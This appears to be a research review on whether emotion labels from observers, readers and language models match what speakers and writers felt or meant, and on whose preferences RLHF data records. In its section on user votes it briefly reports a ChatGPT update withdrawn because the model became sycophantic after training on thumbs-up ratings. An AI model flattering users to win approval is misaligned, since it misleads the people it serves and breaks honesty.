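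On samples at the top level, gpt-oss-20B's own valence predictions agreed with the speakers' ratings at a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. At level 4, the CCC was 0.49 on MuSE and 0.65 on IEMOCAP. At levels 1 and 2, it was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. The researchers left activation out of this analysis because the predictions were too unreliable.

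The same language model was used to select the significant samples and also made the best predictions on them. A transcript that explicitly mentions a bereavement or a promotion is easy both to identify as significant and to make predictions from. But two of the specialised text models did about as well on the top-scoring MuSE samples, so the result isn't unique to that model.

A more basic problem with comparing CCCs between groups is that the score depends on how much people's ratings vary. Suppose a model's prediction equals the speaker's rating plus an independent error with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. If the speakers' ratings have a variance of 1, the predictions have a variance of 5, and the CCC is 2 × 1 / (1 + 5), or 0.33. If the ratings have a variance of 6 and the errors stay the same, the CCC is 2 × 6 / (6 + 10), or 0.75. Personal stories may well range more widely from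 happy to sad than impersonal ones, and that alone could raise the score a good deal.

El-Tawil and colleagues argue that significance adds something beyond the intensity of the feeling, because its correlation with valence was only 0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP. But that correlation would also be near zero if the significant monologues were evenly split between very happy and very sad ones. Comparing the average size of the errors at each level would be a better check. The meaning of personal significance is also unclear on IEMOCAP, where actors improvised somebody else's troubles.

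The idea is still plausible and would be useful if true. A system could limit its guesses about valence to times when the speaker is describing something important in their life.

### Acted scenes and replayed recordings

El-Tawil and colleagues suggest two reasons why speakers and observers agreed much more closely on IEMOCAP than on MuSE. First, IEMOCAP's speakers were actors, who are trained to make feelings visible. Second, they rated themselves after watching the recording, so they saw and heard themselves as the observers did, while MuSE's speakers went by how they had just felt. Because the datasets differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which matters more, but earlier research helps answer that.

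Busso and Narayanan (2008), who helped build the IEMOCAP dataset, compared actors' labels with those of outside raters in *The expression and perception of emotions*. Six of the dataset's ten actors had labelled their own improvised scenes using the same tools as the outside raters. In the first comparison, individual outside raters matched the majority label 79% of the time and the actors matched it 60% of the time, but this favoured the outside raters because the majority label came from them. Busso and Narayanan therefore measured how adding each person's labels changed agreement across the whole pool. Adding an outside rater raised Fleiss' kappa by 0.009 on average, while adding an actor lowered it by 0.022.

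The difference showed up only when people chose emotion words. On the numerical scales, the actors' ratings correlated with other people's as well as the outside raters' did (0.80 compared with 0.79 for valence, and 0.62 compared with 0.59 for activation). Part of the disagreement over words arose because the actors were pickier, rejecting the whole list and typing their own word, such as "irritation" or "curious", for 9.6% of their lines, compared with 1.4% for the outside raters. They also seemed to need a stronger feeling before they would call themselves angry or happy. The high agreement on IEMOCAP's scales is an old finding, and is probably weak evidence about people who aren't performing.

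It is also doubtful that the actors were reporting what they felt. Someone who improvises a furious argument may be enjoying it. Busso and Narayanan assume only that an actor's own label is closer to what the actor intended to convey. *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion* (Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost, 2016) goes further and defines the self-report label as the person's belief about how others will perceive the display, separate from the "felt sense".

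A video game dataset helps a little to separate the two explanations. *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech* (Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2009) uses recordings of 28 people who played a shooting game in teams, in which monsters appeared suddenly and controls stopped working. Afterwards the players watched the recordings and, every ten seconds, rated what they had felt. Six observers rated 2,400 of the speech segments, with three observers rating each one. The players were not acting, but like IEMOCAP's actors they rated themselves from a replay.

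The ordinary correlation between the players' ratings and the observers' average was 0.33 for activation and 0.41 for valence. A CCC can't exceed the ordinary correlation in size, so these players agreed with their observers clearly less than IEMOCAP's actors did with theirs. Watching a replay is therefore not enough to produce agreement like IEMOCAP's, and acting is the most likely explanation for much of the difference. Replay may still partly explain why the players' activation ratings were somewhat related to the observers', while the MuSE speakers' were not. But a player startled by a monster may also be easier to read than a person talking alone, and the observers in the gaming study couldn't see the game.

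Truong and colleagues also trained separate models on the two kinds of rating. Predictions of observers' ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.55 for activation and 0.41 for valence, compared with 0.25 and 0.18 for the players' own ratings. This is probably partly because felt emotion is harder to hear in a voice, but the ratings also differed in other ways. Each observer rating was an average of three people's, which removes some noise, while each player's rating came from one person using the scale in their own way. The models were also tested on players who weren't in their training data, whereas the observers were the same six people throughout. Truong, van Leeuwen and de Jong later found, in *Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space*, that averaging several observers' ratings improves a model's performance.

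The two kinds of label can still be useful together. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict both the actors' own labels and the observers' labels for 967 IEMOCAP lines, which improved its predictions of both. Predictions of the observers' labels improved most on emotionally subtle lines, and predictions of the actors' labels improved most on clear ones.

### How often a feeling shows on the face

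Researchers who study faces have mostly tested whether people who feel an emotion make the expression that is supposed to go with it, rather than whether observers' ratings match what the person felt. Much commercial software has relied on the assumption that people do make the expected expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes Microsoft's description of a product that detected eight states, including contempt and neutral. Microsoft said people everywhere communicate these states "with particular facial expressions".

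Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Their main figures for spontaneous expressions come from a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 19% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions were between 15% and 25%. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32.

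A later meta-analysis by the same pair, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), found similar results. The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.13 in studies that required the full expression and coded it muscle by muscle. It rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions and other coding systems. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30.

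People do much better at producing these expressions on request. In one experiment described by Barrett and colleagues, students in Canada and Gabon practised in front of a mirror, then posed each emotion so that their friends would recognise it. In another, students in five countries acted out short scenarios. In both, people from different cultures posed anger, fear and surprise in broadly similar ways. Yet in the 2021 meta-analysis, the link between feeling and facial expression was weakest for surprise, and in an early version of that analysis, the predicted fear expression appeared no more often than chance would produce. A model trained on posed photographs can therefore learn a widely shared idea of what fear looks like that seldom matches the faces of frightened people.

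People also make these faces without having the feeling. Barrett and colleagues discuss two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is often taken as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

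For someone labelling faces, how often people scowl without being angry matters at least as much as how often angry people scowl. Barrett, writing in Scientific American, says that people in urban cultures make at least part of a scowl in about 35% of angry episodes. If a person is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments, they would scowl in 35 of those. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 1,900 moments, for example while concentrating, they are angry in only 35 of their 130 scowls, or 27%. If they scowl in 1% of the other moments, the share rises to 65%. The 5% and 1% are invented, and most published studies don't report the real figure.

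### Two readings of the same numbers

Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions don't reliably come with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy use the same meta-analysis to argue the opposite in their reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They point out that the association between emotions and expressions is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses of personality and social behaviour. They also think the true association is stronger, because the main analyses left out some evidence. For happiness, this included studies of amusement and studies that followed the same people from moment to moment.

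Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that feelings influence faces, and psychologists testing a theory of emotion can reasonably call it a large effect. But it means that expression accounts for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in how strongly people say they feel. Using the face to guess the strength of a person's feeling, with the best straight-line rule, would reduce the typical error by about 5% compared with guessing the average every time. That isn't nearly enough to label one clip "angry" and treat the label as a fact about the person.

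However, the missing studies could matter for some products. If a person's smiles track their own moods more closely than smiles track moods across many people, software that learns one user's habits could do better than these averages suggest. Comparing group averages is also safer than relying on individual labels, provided that politeness or the presence of a camera affects the groups equally. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, a review of face-reading software, describes the link between face and feeling as moderate at best. It suggests that applied settings may be more promising, because people's spontaneous reactions there may reveal more than the abstract situations typical of laboratory studies.

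Researchers working on MetaTutor, a computer tutoring system, found some evidence that face-reading software can match students' own reports of their emotions. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reports 75.6% overall agreement after the researchers grouped similar emotions, such as anger and frustration. That is high for this literature, but agreement was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise, and a few common emotions can dominate an overall figure.

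People who think facial expressions reveal emotion can also cite much larger datasets. Alan Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to look for 16 facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. According to the abstract, which MindBlog (2020) reproduces, each expression was associated with particular contexts, such as weddings, fireworks or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that people's faces vary with the situation in similar ways in many places. It doesn't show what anyone felt, because the researchers linked faces to settings and had no reports from the people in the videos.

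According to Nikolic and colleagues, Ralph Adolphs, one of Barrett's co-authors in 2019, has since proposed that expressions can be understood as largely independent of conscious experience. That would let researchers attribute emotional states to infants and animals without deciding whether they consciously feel them. If he is right, a face could be good evidence of an emotional state but poor evidence of the feeling, and dataset makers would have to choose which of the two they want to label.

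No instrument can establish what a particular person felt, as a birth record can establish their age. Barrett and colleagues note that bodily measures such as heart rate don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Researchers therefore compare faces with a judgment made by the participant, the scientist or another observer, so what papers call accuracy is agreement with that judgment.

### The legal definition in Europe

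*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and that the act's ban on AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes and doesn't cover inferences from written text, and the act treats emotion recognition systems outside the ban as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines count software as emotion recognition if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

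## Do readers label a text with what its writer felt or meant?

Readers can identify part of what a writer felt or meant. When researchers asked both readers and writers, readers' labels overlapped with the writers' own, but readers agreed with each other more than with the writer. Writers can leave a feeling out or use a polite phrase that carries no feeling, so writing may not be easier to read than a face, even though people choose words to be understood.

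Most text datasets record only what readers thought. GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments, is a standard example and the source of the emotion list that Li and colleagues used. Three to five readers labelled each comment, and according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), they all picked the same emotion for 13.6% of comments. New benchmarks such as *CEI* (2026) still use outside annotators, who infer what a speaker feels when making an indirect remark like "That's certainly one approach". The speaker could be angry, disgusted or amused.

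Some labels also sound like the writer's own when they aren't. In *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, Buechel and Hahn (2017) had annotators label emotions from different perspectives and found that taking the writer's perspective gave better annotations overall, but the annotators hadn't written the texts. Kajiwara, Chu and colleagues (2021) point out in *WRIME* that the "writer" ratings in EmoBank, a related dataset by Buechel and Hahn, are also guesses by people who didn't write the texts.

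### Authors and strangers on the same 729 posts

In the posts that Li and colleagues collected, each writer had ticked every emotion they believed their post expressed. Six strangers also labelled each post. Three "in-group" raters shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three "out-group" raters differed from the writer on at least two of these. The five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received much the same instructions. An emotion counted for a group if most of its members chose it.

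Cohen's kappa between the writers' labels and those of either the human raters or the models ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Anger, love and sadness were among the easier emotions, while relief, realization and approval had the worst results. The table gives precision, recall and F1, averaged over the emotions, with the writers' labels as the standard. For the last column, Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad ones.

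| Who labelled the post | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, seven broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Out-group raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The last column shows that confusion between neighbouring emotions, such as joy and excitement, does not explain most of the errors. If it did, merging the categories would have removed most of them. Merging raised F1, but even the models reached only 0.54.

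The models' lead over the in-group raters came entirely from recall. They caught more of the emotions that authors had ticked because they ticked more emotions in general, and their precision was no better. They labeled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors and just over 4% for each human group. The voting rule may also have widened the gap. An emotion counted for a human group only if at least two of three raters ticked it, so any emotion that only one rater noticed was dropped. The models lost fewer emotions this way because they tended to agree with each other. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

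Matching raters to the author improved their labels, so some of their errors depend on who they are and not only on carelessness. When Li and colleagues compared individual raters instead of votes, in-group raters again had better recall (0.39 against 0.35), but the difference in precision was too small to distinguish from chance. People with a background similar to the author's apparently notice a few more of the author's emotions, but the emotions they name aren't much more likely to be right. The study was too small to show whether age, gender or race mattered most.

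The gain from using in-group raters is also modest. Their F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.28 for out-group raters, where a perfect score is 1. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race had a detectable effect on F1, but the typical score stayed at 0.40.

Two of the researchers read the posts where the labels matched best and worst. The best matches used explicit words, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. One of the worst matches was a post that introduced a pet, "He's a ringneck dove", which its writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other poor matches came from Reddit discussions, where the raters couldn't see the rest of the conversation.

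### What a post expresses and what its writer feels

The writers in this study were asked to tick the emotions their post expressed, not the ones they had felt, and the raters answered nearly the same question. Someone who congratulates an ex on their engagement with "So happy for you both!" could truthfully tick "joy" while feeling miserable. The scores therefore measure whether writers got an emotion across and are at best indirect evidence of what they felt, although Li and colleagues treat the writers' labels as reports of private states.

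Raters would plausibly do even worse at labeling feelings, but these data don't show that, because some writers seem to have already labeled how they felt rather than what the post expressed. Many ticked "neutral" for posts full of emotional language, which makes more sense as a report of their feelings than as a description of the post. The researchers also checked the writers' labels and judged 9.2% of them impossible to justify from the post, but kept them in the analysis because they may still match what the writer felt.

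### How strongly the writer felt it

WRIME comes closer to measuring what writers felt. Kajiwara and colleagues paid 50 Japanese social media users to rate 17,000 of their own past posts for eight emotions, each from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Three other people then rated every post on the same scale. Agreement was 0.55 to 0.59 between pairs of readers and 0.44 to 0.47 between a reader and the writer, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

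On average, readers rated all eight emotions lower than writers did. The averages below are calculated from Kajiwara and colleagues' published counts. The last column shows the share of readers' ratings that were zero for posts whose writers reported a strong emotion.

| Emotion | Writers' average | Readers' average | Strong for the writer, none for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.64 | 18.2% |
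| Anticipation | 0.76 | 0.64 | 32.4% |
| Sadness | 0.69 | 0.49 | 33.6% |
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.57 | 35.8% |
| Trust | 0.43 | 0.09 | 81.5% |
| Disgust | 0.38 | 0.37 | 34.7% |
| Fear | 0.37 | 0.34 | 44.2% |
| Anger | 0.27 | 0.09 | 58.6% |

Anger and trust stand out. One writer posted that their car had a flat tyre and that they had heard it might be mischief. They rated the post 3 for anger and 3 for sadness. All three readers saw sadness and surprise, but two rated anger 0 and the third rated it 1. The wording isn't angry, so a reader has to imagine being the car's owner to recognise the anger.

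Kajiwara and colleagues conclude that readers underestimate writers' emotions. The readers did give lower ratings than the writers, but they were rating the emotions they received from a post, not the emotions they thought the writer had. A reader could suspect that the car's owner was furious and still rate anger at zero, because the post itself didn't convey fury. The writers were rating posts up to nine years old, and may have remembered the occasion as more or less upsetting than it was.

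Dutch students who wrote about their own lives also rated at least some events more extremely than their readers did. In *Emotional Words* (Braun, Goudbeek and Krahmer, 2020), 30 students each wrote four short texts about experiences that had been pleasant or unpleasant, and within or outside their control. They rated each experience from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), and another 60 students rated the texts. For pleasant events outside the writer's control, writers averaged 7.9 and readers 7.1. For unpleasant events outside the writer's control, writers averaged 1.7 and readers 2.4. The differences for events within the writer's control were in the same direction but smaller, and could have been due to chance.

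The students also tagged individual words with any of 22 emotions, and here authors agreed with readers almost as much as readers agreed with each other. Agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, averaged 0.31 among a text's five readers and 0.30 with the author included. One author can't change a six-person score much, since only five of the 15 pairs include them. If the score is treated as a simple average over pairs, agreement between author and reader would be about 0.28. That is still close to 0.31, perhaps because tagging words draws everyone's attention, including the author's, to what is on the page.

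Braun and colleagues link their results to the illusion of transparency, people's tendency to overestimate how visible their feelings are. They cite a 1995 experiment in which people watched recordings of their own faces and saw more intense amusement than outside judges did. By this account, a writer who puts a little anger into a post believes that readers can see it.

### When "thank you" counts as gratitude

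Readers don't always see too little emotion. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people chatted with what they believed was an automated customer-service agent. A person typed the replies, with instructions to steer the customer towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Each participant later labelled their own emotions in each message of their first conversation. Three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages.

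Agreement among the annotators was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows several labels per message. Their average agreement with the customers was 0.21.

The annotators were nearly unanimous about gratitude, for example, with a kappa of 0.96. But of the messages that either an annotator or the customer marked as grateful, both marked only 28%, and the annotator alone marked 56%. This is probably because customers typed "thank you" out of politeness and the annotators took it at face value. The mismatch was larger for "desire", which the annotator alone marked in 91% of cases. A customer who writes "I want a refund" may not think of that as an emotion, so part of this mismatch probably comes from how people understand the word "desire", not from what customers felt.

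By contrast, in more than 70% of cases of fear, relief or admiration, only the customer reported the emotion. When customers felt relief, annotators sometimes labelled the message as gratitude or joy instead. These three emotions were rare, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The customers were also working from assigned scenarios, with no real flight or parcel at stake. But the pattern fits the posts that Li and colleagues examined. Annotators identify emotions by stock phrases, so they miss emotions that have none.

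*Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) found a similar pattern for thoughts that go with emotions. The study started with 1,400 reviews of real, expensive purchases. The writers had rated their own emotions, intentions and "appraisals", which are judgments about the event, such as whether it was fair or who was responsible. Two trained crowdworkers then rated each review on the same points.

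Readers' ratings correlated most strongly with the writers' own on whether the experience had been pleasant, fair and helpful to the writer's goals, and least on how far the writer held circumstances responsible. The correlation was 0.47 for what the writer meant to do next, such as recommending the product. Ratings were missing more often for how far other people or circumstances were responsible and for what the writer expected to happen in future, probably because the accounts seldom made these things clear.

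Yeo and Jaidka call the overall match "at most moderate". They don't report whether readers rated too high or too low, and one can't tell from the correlations. Their abstract mentions effects of these perceptions on readers' behaviour, but the paper includes no measurements of such effects.

### How language models do with each kind of label

Yeo and Jaidka also trained models on the purchase accounts. Models that used readers' ratings to predict the writers' intentions were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than earlier models that had used the writers' own ratings. One would expect this gap if readers' labels lose information about the writer.

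WRIME gave the opposite result. Kajiwara and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on 15,000 posts by 30 people and tested it on 1,000 posts by ten others. It agreed with the new writers' own ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.14 when trained on writers' ratings and 0.24 when trained on the average of three readers' ratings. Neither score is good, since the readers' average agreed with the writers' ratings at 0.49.

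The result doesn't contradict the argument that a model trained on raters' labels learns to reproduce the raters' judgments, because that argument assumes unlimited data and there were only 30 writers. Each writer used the scale in their own way, whereas the readers' labels all came from the same three people, and averaging removed some of the noise. Consistent labels can teach a small model more about emotion in general, even if they are labels for the wrong thing. Giving the writer-trained model each writer's scores on a personality test raised its kappa to 0.18, which suggests that differences between writers were part of the difficulty. The purchase accounts were probably easier to learn from because their writers had followed prompts that asked about their emotions, and so expressed more of what they felt.

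Another way to get the writer's own label is to take it from the text. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named a feeling, in phrases like "I feel scared". They hid the emotion word and had 14 language models guess it. GPT-4o did best, guessing the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar examples. Exact matching is a strict test with 251 possible words, so they also checked whether the guess matched the writer's word on eight basic emotions and two kinds of sentiment. GPT-4o's best score on this test was 44%. The models often got the emotion roughly right but its strength wrong, guessing "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified".

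In a blind comparison, three emotion experts read 213 posts for which GPT-4o's guess had a different profile from the author's word, and chose which of the two words fitted better. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They thought both fitted equally for five, and split three ways on the remaining 22. The experts often disagreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.21), so the model's slight lead means little, but the author's own word had no advantage. A developer who asks experts whether a model's labels look right could approve many that the writer would reject.

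These hidden words are self-reports that people chose for an audience, so "furious" may be partly for effect. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to label the posts without the model's suggestions, so the results can't show whether human readers would have guessed better.

Some datasets contain speakers' labels and others contain observers', so a model might do better when its prompt matches the source of the labels. Meinert, Basile and Koufakou (2026), in *The Role of Emotions*, tested this on both kinds of dataset by varying whether the prompt took the speaker's or the observer's role. They also compared models that generate text, such as Llama 3.1, with models that only encode it, such as RoBERTa. They describe their evidence that matching helps as preliminary and mixed, so asking a model to answer as the writer is not a reliable way to get the writer's answer.

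### Sarcasm, political stance and mental illness

Emotion is the best-studied case, but older work raised the same problem for sarcasm. Li and colleagues describe a 2019 project in which Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy compared the sarcasm writers said they intended with the sarcasm annotators perceived. Writers may not notice when readers miss what they meant. Braun and colleagues cite five experiments from 2005 in which people overestimated how well emotions and sarcasm would come across in email.

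Other datasets use hashtags that writers added to mark their own posts as sarcastic. These labels are easy to collect, and they record what the writers say they meant. However, people have most reason to add such a tag when they fear readers will miss the joke, so tagged posts may not resemble sarcasm in general.

In 2021, Kenneth Joseph and colleagues compared political stances inferred from people's social media posts with the same people's survey answers. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't directly test annotators. If a post seems to support a candidate but its author tells a pollster otherwise, the annotator may have misread the post, or the author may present different views to followers and to pollsters. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to ask authors what they meant by their posts.

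Diagnosing a mental illness takes a clinician, so the writer isn't the final authority here either. In 2019 Sindhu Ernala and colleagues examined models that predicted schizophrenia from social media. The models had learned from public data labelled using signs such as users' statements that they had the condition. They did well on further data labelled in the same way but poorly on posts by patients with a clinical diagnosis. A test set labelled using the same signs would have hidden this failure, much as a test set of raters' labels did in the scowl example.

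### Which errors run in one direction?

Averaging several readers' labels reduces only random errors, so it matters which of their errors are systematic. WRIME is the best dataset for checking this because it has three readers for every post and the writer's own rating of emotional intensity.

Readers' errors about anger clearly lean toward underestimating it. When writers reported strong anger, 58.6% of readers' ratings were zero, but when readers gave a post the top rating for anger, the writer had reported none only about 13% of the time, going by the published percentages. The second figure matters because readers can't rate a post above the top of the scale, so even random errors would look like underestimates when the writer's anger was strong. For surprise, the two figures are 36% and 30%, which is nearly balanced.

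The individual readers' averages show the same pattern. For surprise, they were 0.28, 0.61 and 0.83, on either side of the writers' 0.62, so pooling the readers brought their average close to the writers'. For anger, all three readers averaged near 0.09, about a third of the writers' average, so pooling them didn't bring the average any closer.

So readers do not always underestimate. They did for anger and trust in WRIME and for events beyond the writer's control in the Dutch students' texts. In customer-service chats, annotators overcounted gratitude and undercounted fear. Language models selected too many emotions in one study and chose words that were too mild in another.

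An error that was consistent in direction and size would be fairly harmless for some purposes. If readers reliably caught a third of people's anger, their labels could still show whether anger was rising. Comparing different emotions is riskier. In WRIME, writers reported slightly more trust than disgust, but readers rated disgust about four times as high as trust.

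## Whose wants does the preference data behind chatbots record?

Published preference data mostly records the choices of paid workers. Some judge replies to other people's questions, and others judge replies to questions they wrote for the job. Companies also collect votes from their chatbots' users and have AI models do some of the judging. Of these judges, only the users are normally askers, people who typed a question because they wanted the answer.

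### How RLHF turns choices into behaviour

Language models first learn to predict text, which doesn't by itself make them good at answering questions. Developers commonly address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Each step used different people's judgments.

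OpenAI's customers typed most of the prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. The page carried a notice that OpenAI might train on their data. About 40 contractors then wrote example answers to some of the prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Next, the contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score.

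In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the model moved from its starting behaviour. No person judged these answers. The reward model's scores were a substitute for the judgments of contractors, who were judging in place of the customers.

OpenAI's researchers also influenced the rankings. They chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings, wrote the instructions, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of these contractors and researchers, not to "human values" in general.

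Contractors also evaluated the finished model, and preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A separate group who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of the original 40 contractors. But the new contractors were also reading other people's prompts, and could have misread what customers wanted in the same way.

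### Guessing what a customer wanted

Contractors for InstructGPT had to "infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt" and skip prompts whose task was very unclear (Section 3.3 of the InstructGPT paper). The excerpts from the labelling instructions in Appendix B.2 come from the final evaluations, in which contractors usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When labelling the training data, contractors had put helpfulness to the user first.

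The excerpts define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask. In borderline cases, though, contractors had to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task, so their own preference replaced the user's.

Letting contractors skip unclear prompts probably prevented some bad labels. It also removed from both the training data and the test many of the cases where a contractor and a customer were most likely to disagree.

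Even a contractor who guessed exactly what the customer wanted could be wrong about what the person reading the answer wanted. Some customers were building products for other people, and contractors couldn't see where an answer would end up. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to maximise the time people spend on a platform, which may not be what those people want.

Open datasets often use the same arrangement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five annotators judge each pair of replies to prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. Each label is the rounded average of the three scores that agreed most, so with five annotators, two dissenting scores could be excluded.

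Those dissenters may not have made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagreed in two similar datasets. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Length was a factor in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other.

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply ran to 356 words and the other to 53. The same question could come from someone standing in a jeweller's shop, who might want the short reply, or from someone planning a present for next month, who might want the long one.

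### Paying people to ask

A developer can avoid this guesswork by having the same person write the prompt and judge the replies. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the detailed instructions, the researchers asked them to consider whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me".

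But the workers' needs were partly invented. The researchers sent their regular workers a list of things to try, such as copying a text from the internet and asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points. The list also suggested requesting a very short or very long answer and rewarding the model for complying, or asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, in the hope that the model would object.

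A worker who asks for a summary of a random article can count the bullet points, but is less likely to notice that the summary omits a fact a real reader needed, because the worker has no use for it. Workers were also free to ask about things that mattered to them, so the data probably contains some real needs. But at one point about 20 workers accounted for roughly 80% of the data, so it isn't a broad sample of wants.

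In nearly half of the first batch of comparisons, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. These choices didn't record wants. To make a model harmless, training has to treat the reply the workers rejected as the better one.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, also had people judge replies to their own prompts. They paid 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated up to four replies to their opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes a reply good.

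The PRISM researchers asked each participant to have two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. A participant who asks about religion or abortion may care deeply about the reply, even if they wouldn't have asked without the study. PRISM is therefore better evidence about people's opinions than about their practical needs. It also can't show how long an answer people want, because the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

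### Votes from people using a chatbot

People who use a chatbot in daily life have needs of their own and know what they are. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce one such request and presume that the answers will train a reward model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses side-by-side choices to test new models on a small number of users. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an April 2025 update, then withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had become sycophantic.

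Many signals from live users don't directly show which reply they wanted. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on "Love Reactions", a heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Its developers chose the heart partly because it correlates with measures such as whether users return. Few replies get one, so the data depends on which users choose to react and which replies they react to.

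*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers trained models to predict several kinds of user behaviour. They ended up selecting training examples with two of these models, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. They considered it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. Continuing is especially ambiguous, because a user may write again out of interest or because the first answer didn't help.

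### AI judges and current practice

A language model can also compare the replies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes AI feedback as a major trend and cites early studies in which it did about as well as human feedback or better on benchmarks, at a much lower cost. In one version, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model judges which reply follows them better. Unless the model has other information about the asker, it must use the conversation to infer what they wanted, as a contractor would.

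The table compares the main sources.

| Source of the judgment | Is the judge the asker? | Is the need real? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors judging customers' prompts (Ouyang and colleagues) | No | Mostly, though contractors wrote some prompts |
| Annotators judging saved conversations (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) | No | Usually |
| Crowdworkers judging replies to their own prompts (Bai and colleagues) | Yes | Partly invented |
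| Participants judging replies to their own prompts (Kirk and colleagues) | Yes | Opinions are real, but the study prompted the questions |
| People using a chatbot | Yes | Usually |
| AI models | No | Depends on the prompts |

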